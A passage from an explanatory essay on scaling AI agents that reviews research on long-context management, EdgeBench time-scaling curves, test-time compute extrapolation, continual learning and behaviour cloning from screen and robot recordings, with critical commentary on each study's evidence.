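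In the paper's method, the model reasons for a short stretch, summarises it, and starts the next stretch from the summary. Each stretch therefore resembles the ones it trained on, however long the whole run lasts. With a training budget of 16,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 40% to nearly 70% on a 2025 mathematics competition when it could use half a million tokens. That comparison changes both the training and the number of tokens, so it doesn't show how much better summaries helped. The state of a mathematical argument is probably also easier to summarise than that of a large codebase.

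An agent can also learn when to move work into a separate branch. In 2025, Weiwei Sun and colleagues trained agents to do this, using a technique they call context folding. The agent opens a branch for a subtask. When the agent returns from the branch, the harness removes the branch's steps and keeps a short report. Unlike an ordinary sub-agent, the branch starts with everything the main agent has read. Training penalised agents for doing bulky work outside a branch and for straying from the subtask inside one.

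With an active window of 32,000 tokens, their agent scored 62% on a set of web research questions and 58% on SWE-bench Verified. It matched or beat conventional agents with windows about ten times as large. At least on these tasks, much of the material in a long window is evidently no longer needed by the agent.

Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed the same year, keep a long input out of the context. The input sits in a programming session, and the model writes code that searches it, cuts it into pieces and calls the model again on each piece. For example, the model could split a codebase of 4 million tokens into 400 pieces of 10,000 and ask of each one, "Does this code assume euros?"

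On OOLONG, a benchmark in which a model has to classify and count the entries of a long list, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the list directly and 56.5% as a recursive model. On a harder version about pairs of entries, its score rose from almost zero to 58%. When GPT-5 could write code but not call itself, it scored 36% on the ordinary version, worse than when it read the list directly, and 44% on the harder one.

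Scripts that a model writes on the spot can contain mistakes. *LCM* (Saravia, 2026) describes an alternative, lossless context management, in which fixed software splits the input and handles retries, and the model only reasons about the task. A coding agent built this way, Volt, outperformed Claude Code on OOLONG at lengths from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, so the harness must account for the difference. It is less clear which part of the harness is responsible, or whether the advantage extends to writing software.

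### Does an agent improve while it works?

*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks, including 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation and 19 in professional work such as finance and law. The rest are formal proofs and games. Human experts needed 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320 hours. ByteDance Seed gave each agent at least 12 hours.

The agent can test its work as often as it likes with the tools in its own workspace. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness takes further snapshots at fixed intervals and scores them without telling the agent, so the researchers can measure progress between submissions. They ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far. These are the averages, out of 100:

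| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | Gain, 2 to 4 hours | Gain, 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

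More time helps every model, but a better model can need much less of it. Opus 4.8 got about as far in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in twelve.

The researchers fitted the averages with a log-sigmoid, a curve that looks like a stretched S when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

S(t) is the best score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how sharply the curve rises. With a ceiling of 54, a t_mid of 51 minutes and a β of 1.11, the curve matches Opus 4.8's scores at two-hour intervals to within half a point. Extended to 72 hours, it reaches 53.6, so another 60 hours of work would add only about 2 points.

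An agent's best score can rise over time without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances at a high score. To test for learning, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, each allowing 12 hours per task. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, and only the best counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1.

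Building on earlier work scored 6.9 points higher than starting over every two hours. But that work includes half-finished code, and losing it at each restart would put an agent at a disadvantage even if it learned nothing from feedback. A stricter test would keep the code and erase only the agent's notes and memory of what happened.

In one example of this improvement, a GPT-5.5 agent had to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw detector data. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Early on, the judge's component scores showed that the agent's estimates of the two black holes' speed and separation were weak. In the fifth hour, the agent worked only on these estimates and raised that component from 64.2 to 89.0. The overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

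This agent could get a new score from a judge every two minutes. A coding agent with good tests has similar feedback, but few people working on a legal brief or a research plan do.

### Is the curve a law?

ByteDance Seed calls the log-sigmoid a scaling law, mainly because it fits so well. For the average over all 134 tasks, R² is at least 0.997 for every model, where 1 is a perfect fit. The curve also fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18.

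The high R² is weak evidence for the log-sigmoid in particular, because many smooth curves that rise and level off would also fit. The best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the jumps. In the paper's comparison, the log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other S-shaped curves had errors of 0.398 to 0.404. Even a straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of only 0.717.

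Forecasting is a better test. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point. But there was little left to predict, because GPT-5.5 gained only 3.9 points between 6 and 12 hours and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 2.0.

The ceiling is much harder to determine. GLM-5.1 gained about 4.5 points with each doubling of time and hadn't begun to level off. Ceilings of 60 and 100 both reproduce its published scores to within 0.4 points. Their predictions differ by only about 3.5 points at 72 hours, so even a three-day run might not be enough to determine which is closer. The formula is useful for predicting scores over the next few hours, but not for estimating the ceiling of a model like GLM-5.1.

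The paper also offers an explanation for the shape. Imagine that a task consists of many small pieces of score, and that each piece an agent has unlocked helps it to unlock others. Let x be the share unlocked so far. Progress needs both unlocked pieces to build on and locked ones to aim for, so its rate is proportional to x(1 − x). If each further step in difficulty also multiplies the amount the agent has to search, progress depends on the logarithm of time:

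dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid, so the curve could arise from a plausible process. But the researchers don't measure the links between the pieces of a task, and they assume the relation between difficulty and search that puts the logarithm into the equation. They say the law can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks or when tasks progress at very different speeds. The law describes averages, so a single task may stay on a plateau for hours and then jump.

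One laboratory, ByteDance Seed, wrote the tasks, ran the agents and fitted the curves. It chose tasks that no current agent could complete perfectly and that reward continued work. It excluded tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as operating a graphical interface, so the expense form would probably not have qualified. The results therefore show that agents can improve steadily on tasks chosen to leave room for improvement, but the average over a company's real jobs could be quite different. ByteDance Seed has released 51 of the tasks and its evaluation software, so other laboratories can test at least part of the claim.

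The researchers also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which all models started with similar scores, about 7 out of 100, and measured the gain over two hours. That gain grew eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so the larger gain didn't come only from submitting more often. But models with equal first scores may still differ in what they know. A model that knows more about a subject may also make better use of feedback on it, which would appear as faster learning on this test.

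### More computing than in training

A model may improve during a long run only because its developer trained it on runs of that length. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes this from compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving beyond the lengths it was trained on. For example, if developers trained models with chains of reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens, some models would stop improving at around that length, while others would keep improving at a million tokens or more.

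A single huge training task could make the maximum misleading, so he sets the boundary, N, at a percentile. At least 99% of all training computing must go to tasks that individually use no more than N. He then describes a model's extrapolation with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model trained up to 100,000 tokens improves until it reaches 2 million, its ceiling is 20.
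- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier curve would have predicted. If a score of 50% at N should have risen to 60% at ten times N but rose only to 55%, the slope there is 0.5.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 couldn't extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easiest where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. If he is right, a safety test that gives a model a modest budget could badly underestimate what the model can do with a large one.

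Independent work supports the first part of his account. *e3*, a paper on training models to explore, found that most existing reasoning models did not keep improving beyond their training budget, but that models can learn to do so if training teaches them to try several hypotheses and check them before answering. *Reasoning Cache* offers another way to extrapolate, and its increase from 16,000 to half a million tokens would give a ceiling of at least 30 if the scores kept rising throughout.

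The evidence on the leading commercial models is weaker, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use on each training task. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the computing budget, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only at higher budgets. This supports Tillman's worry about tests. But without the training figures, outsiders can't tell whether those budgets, or those of the long *EdgeBench* runs, exceeded N.

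The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for the models of every release period it examined. That number grew from one period to the next. Better extrapolation could explain the growth, but so could longer training runs.

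Long jobs are also easy to mistake for extrapolation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a larger task takes more compute even at a fixed level of ability, just as a person needs about twice the hours for twice the work. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a codebase ten times larger may therefore show no extrapolation. To measure extrapolation, a developer has to know N and give the same model more compute on the same task.

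### Should lessons stay in the context?

After 12 hours on the currency job, the coding agent has learned that the tax report breaks if totals are rounded too early. The next agent to work on the finance system should know this too. The harness could save it as a note and put it into future contexts, or the developer could train it into the weights.

Epoch AI, which proposed very large contexts for this kind of learning, suggests that a learned KV cache could hold the detail that a written summary loses. Such a cache is a compact set of keys and values trained to represent a long body of material. In 2025, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues built these caches, which they call cartridges, and matched the quality of an ordinary long prompt with 38.6 times less memory. Their method trains the cache but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it falls between the two sides.

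Current models also have trouble using long experience well. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Epoch AI says that a model can also give too much weight to its earlier mistakes in a conversation, so users prefer to start a new one. A complete record of 12 hours of failed attempts might therefore harm the coding agent's work as well as help it.

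On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel objects that a cache that grows with everything the model learns from every user can't scale. He says people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. Someone who has fixed a hundred rounding errors remembers a principle and forgets most of the individual cases. Patel also estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

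Patel's argument about the cache is stronger for lessons that apply to everyone than for facts about one company. With a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, storing a million-token record for each of a million users would take about 890 terabytes, which is feasible. But finding the principle that a million users' mistakes have in common would require a model to attend to all of those records at once, which no model could do.

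The hotel cap belongs in a file rather than in weights that many companies share, because it changes, it is private, and an administrator can correct a line in a file much more easily than a fact spread over billions of parameters. Skill at finding rounding errors is a better candidate for training into the weights, since it is useful everywhere and hard to write down in full.

### Changing the weights during use

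Researchers have begun to test ways of doing this. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT presented SEAL, in which a model writes its own study notes about a new text and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers afterwards. The researchers asked questions about passages that the model could no longer see:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
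|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could use to answer questions. Most of the improvement came from restating the content in several forms, and a fairly small model learned to write these restatements about as well as GPT-4.1. But when the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones. An agent that learned about the tax report on Monday might forget it by Friday.

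Test-time training treats the context as training data. As the model reads, it predicts each stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts some of its weights to reduce the errors. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested a version with 3 billion parameters in late 2025. Its loss fell with longer context about as much as a full-attention model's did. At 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster than the full-attention model because its work per token didn't grow with the context.

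However, full attention was much better at finding a specific hidden fact. As with the fixed-size layers described earlier, the model has to select what to keep before the question arrives. Changes of this kind are better suited to capturing the general patterns of a codebase than to retaining an exact cost code.

A more limited method changes only the weights that produce the model's queries. The stored keys and values stay the same, so the model doesn't have to reread the context, and the new queries can raise the attention score of a relevant passage among many irrelevant ones. This helps the model use a context it already has, but the model still needs that context afterwards.

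None of these experiments resembles the system Patel wants, in which one model learns from millions of users over months. The developer of such a system would have to prevent forgetting, keep one customer's secrets out of another customer's answers, and notice when users were teaching the model something false. The developer would also need to know which actions led to a good result. Qiu notes a related problem even in systems that only gather context, where a single score at the end doesn't show which of the agent's questions were useful.

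## Learning from recorded human actions, on screens and with robots

Behaviour cloning doesn't need a score, because the model copies someone who already does the job well. Suppose software records a clerk's screen, keyboard and mouse while she files an expense claim. At each step t, the model receives everything the clerk has seen so far (the observations o) and everything she has done so far (the actions a). It then gives a probability to each action she could take next. Training lowers this loss:

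L = − Σ_t log p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

This is the pretraining loss applied to actions and summed instead of averaged. If the model gives 90% probability to the clerk's click on "new claim", 50% to the date she types and 80% to her click on "save", the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02.

Like the loss for text, this loss counts every item equally. Forgetting to click "save" changes only one action out of perhaps forty, but it loses the whole claim. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, found this problem in models they trained to play video games. In one maze in the shooter Quake, the player must press three red buttons to open a door. The models consistently failed to press all three, because a run that misses a button looks almost the same as an expert's run. They succeeded much more often when the researchers added the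 written instruction "press the red button".

The loss also penalises good alternatives. If the clerk clicks "save" and the model would have pressed Ctrl+S, training penalises the shortcut. Training also teaches the model to copy the clerk's mistakes, such as picking the wrong cost code.

### How small errors add up

A model that chooses the right action 99% of the time seems reliable, but a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. If errors are independent and the model never repairs one, the share of runs without any error is the accuracy multiplied by itself once per step:

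| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In real runs, a model can often undo a mistake. But a mistake can also take it to a screen that no clerk in the recordings reached, such as a half-deleted claim, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the first error ruins every later step. A model with 99% accuracy per step would then get an average of 11 steps wrong in a 50-step run and 37 in a 100-step run, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps.

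One remedy is to record people recovering from difficult situations. Yue and colleagues had a person watch a trained model play. When the model got stuck, the person took over, steered it back to a normal situation and handed back control. They trained only on the person's actions in these recordings, which made up less than 1% of their labelled data.

A model can also predict the recorded actions well for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a model learns to drive from video in which the car's own brake light is visible. The light is nearly always on when the car brakes, so the model may learn to brake when it sees the light instead of when it sees an obstacle. Researchers call this causal confusion. In video games, a model that chooses 20 actions a second can usually be right by repeating its last action.

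Yue and colleagues built a simplified version of the braking problem, with one input for the obstacle, one for the brake light and three of random noise. A linear model could represent the right rule but made no progress toward learning it. Networks with more layers learned to rely on the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster.

For their full-size game models, they replaced some video frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the action history unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed. Predictions generally changed more for larger models and for models trained on more data, except on the smallest dataset. This suggests that scale makes models less likely to just repeat the last action. But a model can score well on this measure by responding to the wrong part of the picture, and scores kept rising even after a model had begun to memorise its training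 data.

Some failures come from differences between recorded and live images rather than from the choice of actions. The team's early models did well on recordings and badly in live games, partly because the recordings had been through video compression and the live picture had not. The training and playing software also used different functions to shrink the picture, which affected the model even though people couldn't see the difference. So an expense assistant that predicts recorded clicks well still needs to be tested on a live form.

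### Recovering the actions from a video

Recording people with a key logger is expensive. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of 22,000 computer tasks that took six months and more than $32,000 to annotate, or about $1.45 a task. But the internet has millions of hours of tutorials and livestreams that show people using software.

An inverse dynamics model infers the clicks and keystrokes that such videos leave out. Behaviour cloning has to predict an action from what came before it, while an inverse dynamics model also sees what came after:

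Behaviour cloning: p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

Inverse dynamics: p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

Here T is the last frame of the clip. The second problem is much easier. Nobody can be sure what the clerk will type in an empty date field, but once a "7" has appeared there, she almost certainly pressed the 7 key. A modest amount of labelled video can therefore train an inverse dynamics model, which then labels a much larger collection. A second model learns from that collection to predict the next action. In 2022, OpenAI used this method at scale to train a Minecraft agent that could take in six seconds of video at a time.

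Some actions leave no immediate trace on the screen. If someone presses Cmd+C to copy text, a labeller can't detect it until the text reappears somewhere else, perhaps minutes later. Other actions, such as clicking a button that doesn't respond, can't be recovered at all.

### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence applied this method to general computer use. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings labelled by contractors, then used the model to label 11 million hours of video, 275 times as much. FDM-1's training videos came from this larger collection.

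The labelling model starts with every action in a clip hidden. It predicts all of them, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and uses those to help predict the rest. It repeats this until it has labelled the whole clip. For example, a clear paste can help it identify an ambiguous copy earlier in the clip. The company says typos were extremely common when it used a simpler training method.

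FDM-1 works from continuous video at 30 frames a second, while most computer-use agents work from occasional screenshots. Continuous video helps with dragging, scrolling and 3D modelling, where the movement between screenshots matters. FDM-1's video encoder, the component that turns frames into tokens, fits an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, or between five and six tokens a frame. At this rate, all 11 million hours would come to about 6.6 trillion tokens, comparable to the amount of text in a large pretraining run.

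Actions are also turned into tokens, with one for each key press, key release and scroll. Mouse movements are harder to encode because on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the pointer's position can change between frames in about 8 million ways. Standard Intelligence splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part and sorts each part into one of 49 bins, which leaves 2,401 combinations. The bins are narrower for smaller movements, so the model can be precise when the pointer is close to a button. FDM-1 also predicts where the next click will land, which keeps the pointer moving toward that spot.

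To test its labels, Standard Intelligence compared models trained on machine-labelled video with models trained on the contractors' recordings. The models trained on machine-labelled video were better at hitting targets, remembering symbols and operating interfaces, but improved more slowly on typing and verbal tasks. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the labels and is considering a mixture of the two kinds of data. This weakness matters for an expense assistant because it has to type amounts exactly, whereas its clicks can be a few pixels off.

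The company also fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data, and the model then steered a real car around a block in San Francisco through a web interface. It started out predicting the driver's key presses with 50% accuracy, and it did better than a model with the same video encoder but no training on internet video. The 50% figure means little because there were only three options (left, right and no key), and a driver on a straight road presses nothing most of the time.

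All these results come from Standard Intelligence's own tests. The company chose the tasks and doesn't report FDM-1's size or its score on any public benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model uses a computer better than agents trained in other ways. Chance is less of a concern, because the company ran 5,000 attempts per task for each version of the model.

### Two experiments with tutorial videos

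Two research groups have tried the method on smaller models and public tests. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One model found each action and its type, and another worked out the details, such as the position of a click. GPT-5 then wrote a short reason for each step, based on the screen before and after it and the presenter's words.

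The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this material and then on a smaller set of human-annotated recordings. They tested it on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. To see how the amount of video mattered, they repeated the training with half the video and with none, and kept the second stage the same:

| Share of the video data | OSWorld-Verified, tasks completed | AgentNetBench, steps correct |
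|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 68.1% |
| 100% | 15.8% | 69.3% |

More video helped on both tests, but the second half helped less than the first. The last 2.5 points on OSWorld-Verified are about nine tasks and could be partly luck. The video also came with reasons written by GPT-5, a stronger model, so some of the gain may come from those explanations instead of the presenters' actions.

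The labels were much less accurate than a key logger's would be. On test recordings, the first model found 70% of all actions but only 8% of individual key presses, which are hard to see on a screen. When people checked 500 predictions on ordinary YouTube videos, the details were right 66% of the time. If both rates hold for the same videos, fewer than half of the actions ended up with a correct label. Surprisingly, a model can still learn from such data, perhaps partly because the second stage of training used clean recordings.

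Song and colleagues concentrated on better labels. They wrote a program that clicked, typed and scrolled on live web pages. Because the program chose each action, they knew the right label without paying anyone to add it. They collected about 600,000 examples, each with screenshots from before and after the action. They then trained an inverse dynamics model on these examples and used it to label the actions in 53,125 tutorial videos for 69 applications.

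On test examples, it got 91.7% of actions completely right, compared with 72.3% for TongUI, an earlier system that uses an existing computer-use agent to label the videos. But these examples came from the same automatic browsing as the training data, so accuracy on real tutorials may be lower. The 66% that Lu and colleagues found on YouTube isn't directly comparable.

The group's most informative experiment used the same videos twice, once with each system's labels. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

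| Model and test | No training on the videos | TongUI's labels | *Watch and Learn* labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

TongUI's poor labels helped Qwen, which could barely use a computer, but harmed UI-TARS, which had already been trained as a computer-use agent. The comparison was matched, so the labels must be responsible for the harm. They came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B itself, so training on them taught the model its own mistakes. More recordings therefore help a model only if their labels are better than those it could already produce.

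It is harder to say which group's method is better. The two groups evidently tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B differently, since Lu and colleagues report a starting score of 4.5% on OSWorld and Song and colleagues report 1.9%. Lu and colleagues also trained on human-annotated recordings, while Song and colleagues reached 13.0% by training on the videos alone.

Song and colleagues also gave models the recordings as context instead of training on them. For each task, they searched YouTube for a relevant tutorial, labelled the actions in it and added it to the prompt of an existing model. OpenAI's o3 improved from 21.8% to 24.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 43.9% to 45.5%. For o3, video frames without action labels gave no improvement, and neither did labelled videos about unrelated tasks. Frames with action labels raised its score to 23.0%, and adding explanations written by another model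 raised it to 24.3%. Recordings can therefore be used for both context scaling and action scaling, but the gain from context was small and depended on finding the right video.

### Scaling laws for imitation

These experiments tested only two or three dataset sizes, too few to fit a curve. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, by researchers at Microsoft, used 8.6 years of recorded play from the multiplayer game Bleeding Edge. The researchers trained some models to predict the players' next action and others, called world models, to predict the next picture from earlier pictures and actions. An agent can use a world model to plan, but the world model itself doesn't act.

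For both, they asked how a developer with more computing should divide it between a larger model and more data. If C is the training compute, the best number of parameters N grows as C^a and the best amount of data D as C^b. The last two columns show what ten times the compute should buy:

| What the model predicts | How it takes in each picture | a | b | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
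| Next picture | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Next picture | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Next action | one list of numbers | 0.66 | 0.34 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

The first row matches Chinchilla's rule for text. The third is very different, even though its models had the same design as those in the second. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a picture and the action that follows it take up 556 tokens, of which only 16 describe the action. A model trained to predict actions learns only from predicting those 16, or 3% of the tokens. The same action also fits many situations, since a player may run straight ahead to chase an enemy or to escape from one. To check this explanation, the researchers trained tiny models on Shakespeare, first on every character and then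 on only one in 16, with the characters merged into two groups. The exponent a fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

The contrast between the last two rows is less certain than it looks, because much of it comes from the choice of fitting method. The researchers had two ways of fitting the exponents but could use only one for the third row. That method gives a = 0.47 for the fourth row instead of 0.66. At 0.47, the advice to a developer is to enlarge the model and the data about equally, rather than mostly the model.

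The researchers tested the world-model law by training a model of 894 million parameters with ten times more compute than any they had used for the fit. The best model size and amount of data came out close to the prediction. They did not test the imitation laws this way.

Yue and colleagues studied a situation that most developers are in, where recordings are limited and a model has to go over them several times. They collected more than 8,300 hours of play from over 40 games. For the scaling study, they trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 7,000 hours. For the largest model, the error followed this curve:

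L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

D is the number of video frames, and L is perplexity on the keyboard actions. Perplexity is the loss converted back from a logarithm, so a perfect prediction gives 1. The constant 1.111 is the perplexity that unlimited data would give, which corresponds to a typical probability of 90% for the key the player actually pressed. Each doubling of the data removes 15% of the remaining gap to that level, so halving the gap takes about 19 times as many recordings. The curve fits well, but it has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only five points.

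Larger models made better use of the full dataset. In a simple shooting game, the score (hits on the enemy minus hits received) was 24 for the smallest model and 21, 28 and 37 for successively larger ones. In a driving game, size made no consistent difference. When the researchers watched videos of the models playing, without knowing which was which, they preferred the largest. But a model has to react in time to play, which limits its size. The games needed 20 frames a second, and on a high-end home graphics card the smallest model could process 80 and the largest 40.

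### When lower loss doesn't mean better actions

Most of these curves measure how well a model predicts human actions, but developers want a model that completes tasks. The Microsoft researchers argue that loss is a good proxy for task performance as long as the model never sees the same data twice. They reanalysed an earlier study of Atari games and NetHack, and found that lower loss correlated with higher scores in every game (correlation stronger than −0.94). But the demonstrator in that study was a skilled computer program that always played the same way. Human recordings include weak players, and a model can lower its loss by predicting their mistakes better.

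Yue and colleagues found a case where a lower loss did not clearly improve play. They used an inverse dynamics model to label public game videos, which made a dataset about ten times as large as their own. They trained a 600-million-parameter model first on these videos and then on their own recordings. Its loss was substantially lower than that of a model trained only on their recordings, but evaluators did not significantly prefer its play, and its scores were slightly better in one of the two simple games and slightly worse in the other.

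The researchers suspect that the public videos taught the model movements that look odd in the games they tested. If so, the extra data improved the model's predictions on average without improving its actions in a particular game. This is a reason for caution about FDM-1's approach, which also relies on machine-labelled video to improve actions, but it doesn't refute that approach, because FDM-1's corpus is much larger and its own tests measure success at tasks.

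### What robots learn from variety

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two other institutes in China found that prediction error on recordings left out of training was often a poor guide to how well a robot did the task, so they ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

People demonstrated each task with a hand-held gripper that recorded its own movements, so they could work anywhere without bringing a robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, pour water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In another, it had to place a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations. They separately varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations, and scored each robot from 0 to 1 in places or with objects it had not trained on.

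The robots' scores rose steadily as the training data included more places and more objects, and in both cases the gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law. With eight kinds of bottle or mouse in the training data, the robots scored above 0.8 on new ones, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New places were harder than new objects.

Repeating a demonstration in the same place helped only up to a point. The researchers paired each place with a different object and found where extra demonstrations stopped helping:

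| Pairs of a place and an object | Demonstrations at which the score levelled off | Per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 50 |
| 16 | 800 | 50 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 50 |

They then tried this recipe of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the robots succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the researchers chose the amount of data before they saw the outcome.

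The researchers extrapolate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times the 32 that gave 0.93. They have not tested this prediction, and each curve is based on only six points. Each robot also learned only one task, so the study does not show how many recordings a robot would need to carry out a new kind of task on request.

In the same study, imitation also depended heavily on earlier training. The robots' software started from DINOv2, a model that had already learned to recognise objects and layouts from ordinary images. With this start, the water-pouring robot scored 0.90. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the demonstrations alone, it scored 0.03. Using a larger vision model also helped, with scores of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for three sizes, but enlarging the part that generates movements did not.

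Much larger robot collections exist, such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. But according to the Tsinghua study, models trained on it still need extra demonstrations when they are used in a new place. This fits the finding on variety, since a million trajectories can cover few settings for any one task.

If the same holds for screens, a company that wants an expense assistant should record 50 claims in each of 32 different finance systems rather than 1,600 in one. But if the assistant will only use one system, most of that variety is unnecessary.

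### How far a few hundred recordings can go

A very small dataset can greatly improve a strong pretrained model if the data is carefully prepared. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in one day, at about three minutes each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote out the reasoning that might have led to each human action and proposed nine other reasonable actions at the same point. These alternatives address the weakness of a loss that accepts only one right answer.

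The researchers used the resulting data to train Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than those in the video experiments. The trained model, PC Agent-E, scored about 2.4 times as high as the original on 141 Windows tasks. It also beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had supplied the extra actions, even when Claude could reason at length.

However, PC Agent-E trained on more than the 312 human recordings. Claude proposed nine actions for each human one, so it supplied about nine-tenths of the 27,000 training examples made from the recordings. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently a strong model's knowledge can be transferred with a few human recordings as a guide, but not that 312 recordings would be enough without such a model. Nobody carried out Claude's proposals, so the data doesn't include their results, and PC Agent-E couldn't learn from it how to recover from a bad one.

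He and colleagues also found that some benchmarks can make an agent that gives up easily look more capable than it is. These benchmarks include impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring failure at any point. A weaker model scored much higher on these tasks than a stronger one, so the researchers removed them from their version of the benchmark.

In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and built a large dataset for six platforms, from Windows to iOS. Most of it consists of 17.1 million examples of locating something on a screen, such as the button that matches a description. It also has 19,000 trajectories, only about 4,000 of which have a clear goal. The resulting model completed 47.4% of the tasks in a web benchmark, 26.6 percentage points more than the baseline.

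To gather the other 15,000 trajectories, the researchers first let models such as GPT-4o and Claude explore software on their own. The models kept doing similar things, while a simple program that chose actions at random reached many more different screens, even though its sessions had no purpose. This is another sign that variety matters, but it also suggests that learning how software works and learning how to do a task need different data. Random clicking can teach a model what a save button looks like and what happens when it is pressed, but not that it should check the hotel cap first.

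### Who supplies the recordings

Public video is cheap to collect, but developers don't own the copyright. For this reason, Yue and colleagues released their 8,300 hours of paid recordings but not their much larger collection of public videos. Recordings also go out of date as interfaces change, so Lu and colleagues used only videos less than five years old.

Software companies can record their own users. The developer of Bleeding Edge collected the game's data under the licence agreement that players accept. The researchers removed the players' account names, and an ethics board approved the study. Recordings of office work are more sensitive, because a person's screen and keyboard input can include passwords, private messages and other people's data.

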